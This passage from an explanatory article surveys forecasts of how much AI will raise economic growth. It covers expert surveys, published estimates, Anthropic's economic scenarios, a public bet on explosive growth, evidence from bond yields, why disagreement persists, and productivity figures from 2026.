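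The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region changed little. Everyone answered before AI's mathematical results of October 2026, which may have changed some people's minds about AI.

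### Published forecasts and Anthropic's scenarios

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of AI's effect on growth. The table lists some of them, each with an assumption that helps explain the result.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points more | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points more | AI creates no new or better products |
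| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points more | Most firms adopt AI, but robots don't improve |
| Korinek and Suh | Rises to 18 percent | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | Rises to 30 percent | Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output |

These forecasts are less independent than they look. The IMF's estimate for Europe and the European Central Bank's for the euro area both use Acemoglu's method. Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton all assume that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect. Several low forecasts could therefore be wrong for the same reason. The Bank for International Settlements took its figure for AI's effect on productivity, 1.5 points a year, from earlier forecasts, including Goldman Sachs's.

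The highest figure isn't quite a forecast either. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. He thinks such growth will take longer and that the model may be wrong.

The Anthropic model mentioned earlier, in which AI makes American output in 2030 between 1.6 and 32.4 percent higher, comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published through the AI company's Anthropic Institute. The paper describes its three cases as scenarios rather than predictions and attaches no probabilities to them, so the 15 percent growth in the extreme case is not Anthropic's forecast.

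The extreme case is also not an upper limit, because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation. Almost all of its extra growth therefore comes from automating office work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who read a draft considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest case understated what the data already showed.

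Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. When they put typical answers into the model, economic output in 2030 was about 10 percent higher than without AI, which amounts to more than 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Yet members of the public expected total growth of only 2.4 percent a year when Karger and colleagues asked them about it directly.

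Anthropic's survey took place in August 2026, several months after the other one ended, so opinions may have changed. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many people haven't worked out what their views about AI imply for growth. It could also mean that the model converts AI's abilities into output too easily.

### What people will bet on

In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet against William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American income per person rises within a single year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its probability of winning is 20 percent.

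The odds only set limits on what each side believes. MacAskill could think the chance is 25 percent and Moll could think it is 1 percent, and both would be happy with the terms. The threshold is also so high that Moll would win the bet even if growth broke from its old trend and reached 10 percent a year.

Bond prices reveal the views of people with much more money at stake. In the standard theory, the interest rate after inflation is

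r = ρ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and γ is the same aversion to risk as in Lucas's formula. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 15 percent growth, the rate would be 16 percent.

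From 2020 to 2025, 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded less than 3 percent, so investors can't have been confident that growth was about to explode. But these yields are weak evidence against a smaller chance of it. If growth exploded, people would be so rich that a fixed payment would be worth almost nothing to them. A 20 percent chance of this would lower the bond's price by at most 20 percent, however extreme the growth. Spread over 30 years, that would raise the yield by at most 0.74 points, and even a 50 percent chance would add no more than 2.3 points. Government borrowing and demand from pension funds also move yields, so a change of 0.74 points would be hard to attribute to AI.

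### Why argument has changed few minds

Clancy, who has debated explosive growth for years and doubts it will happen, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models can produce either ordinary or explosive growth depending on their assumptions, as Jones and Tonetti's simulations do. People therefore rely on what they already believed, which comes from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

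Bayes' rule shows why this could keep reasonable people from agreeing. It multiplies a person's starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both groups in the tournament saw evidence that was twice as likely if explosive growth was coming. The superforecasters would go from 2.5 to about 5 percent and the AI experts from 25 to 40 percent. Both would have reacted correctly, but the gap would have grown from 22.5 points to about 35. Raising the superforecasters to 50 percent would take evidence that was 39 times as likely if explosive growth was coming.

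Waiting for more data doesn't do much to settle the disagreement either. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 25 percent chance over the next 75 years and thinks it equally likely to start in any year. Ten years without it should lower that estimate only to about 22 percent.

Clancy's account fits the AI experts in the tournament well, but the superforecasters less well. Their median forecast halved, a large response to weak arguments, and moved away from the AI experts' median. They may have responded more to one another's forecasts than to the AI experts' reasoning. The account also can't explain the large disagreements that Karger and colleagues found among people with the same training, unless their starting beliefs differ for reasons other than their profession.

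There is some support for the idea that strong evidence would change forecasters' minds. Acemoglu reportedly became more worried about near-term disruption after recent advances in AI, whereas months of structured argument left the tournament's participants as far apart as before.

Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders generalise from their surroundings. Someone whose own work has changed completely in a year may expect hospitals and building sites to change as quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15 percent. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has told people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

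Working close to AI doesn't seem to be enough to produce such forecasts. The AI experts in Karger's survey gave a median of 3 percent for the late 2040s, only half a point above the economists'. Nearly half of these experts worked in policy rather than at AI companies, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the best-known insiders aren't typical. Closeness to AI also doesn't explain the forecasts of people such as Tamay Besiroglu, who argue from growth models. Moll and Imas suggest that these forecasters may have been swayed by the elegance of the mathematics.

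Economists, too, may generalise from their surroundings, since universities change slowly. Even if Moll and Imas are right about where the high forecasts come from, the forecasts could still be correct.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the disagreement to economists taking bottlenecks much more seriously than AI researchers do. This explanation best fits Karger's finding that people disagree even when they assume the same AI. It also makes the dispute easier to test, because people can already observe bottlenecks in industries where AI does much of the work.

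### Early signs and the latest figures

Higher scores on AI tests probably won't bring the two sides together, because many sceptics already expect AI to become very capable. Data on output after AI has taken over a large share of the work would be more useful. In one version of GATE, world output grows 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. If AI reached that share and growth stayed near 3 percent for several years, the model would be wrong. Growth above 10 percent soon after AI surpassed people at most work would show that economists who expect 3.5 percent are wrong.

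The answer may come sooner from the software industry. AI now writes nearly all the code at many firms. If those firms began releasing much more useful software, that would suggest that the remaining human tasks are a weaker constraint than sceptics think.

National figures can't yet show which of Anthropic's scenarios is right, because almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. Even then, a smaller effect would take longer to detect. If annual growth varies randomly by about 2 percentage points, as assumed earlier, confirming an increase of 2 points would take about four years of data, and confirming one of 0.4 points would take 100 years. Growth of 15 percent would be obvious within a year.

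Changes in how income is divided could be an earlier warning sign. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. Overall American unemployment was 4.1 percent in September 2026, according to Zhao Ying's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

Recent growth in US output per hour is poor evidence of a technology boom. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, but firms can raise it without better technology, by buying more equipment or using existing workers and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which corrects for this, grew by only 0.07 percent over the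 same year. That measure is noisy, so one year of it doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Overall economic growth in 2026 shows no break from the past either, at under 2 percent in the United States and about 3 percent worldwide.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, attributed the weak productivity figures to a "J-curve", in which firms first pay to reorganise their data and working methods and see the gains later. Zhao reports that McCrory used the time users save on real tasks to estimate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The delay is plausible, because earlier technologies also took years to raise productivity. But without a date for the gains, the explanation is consistent with any number of disappointing years. If growth did rise by the full 1.8 points, about five years of data would be enough to confirm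 it.
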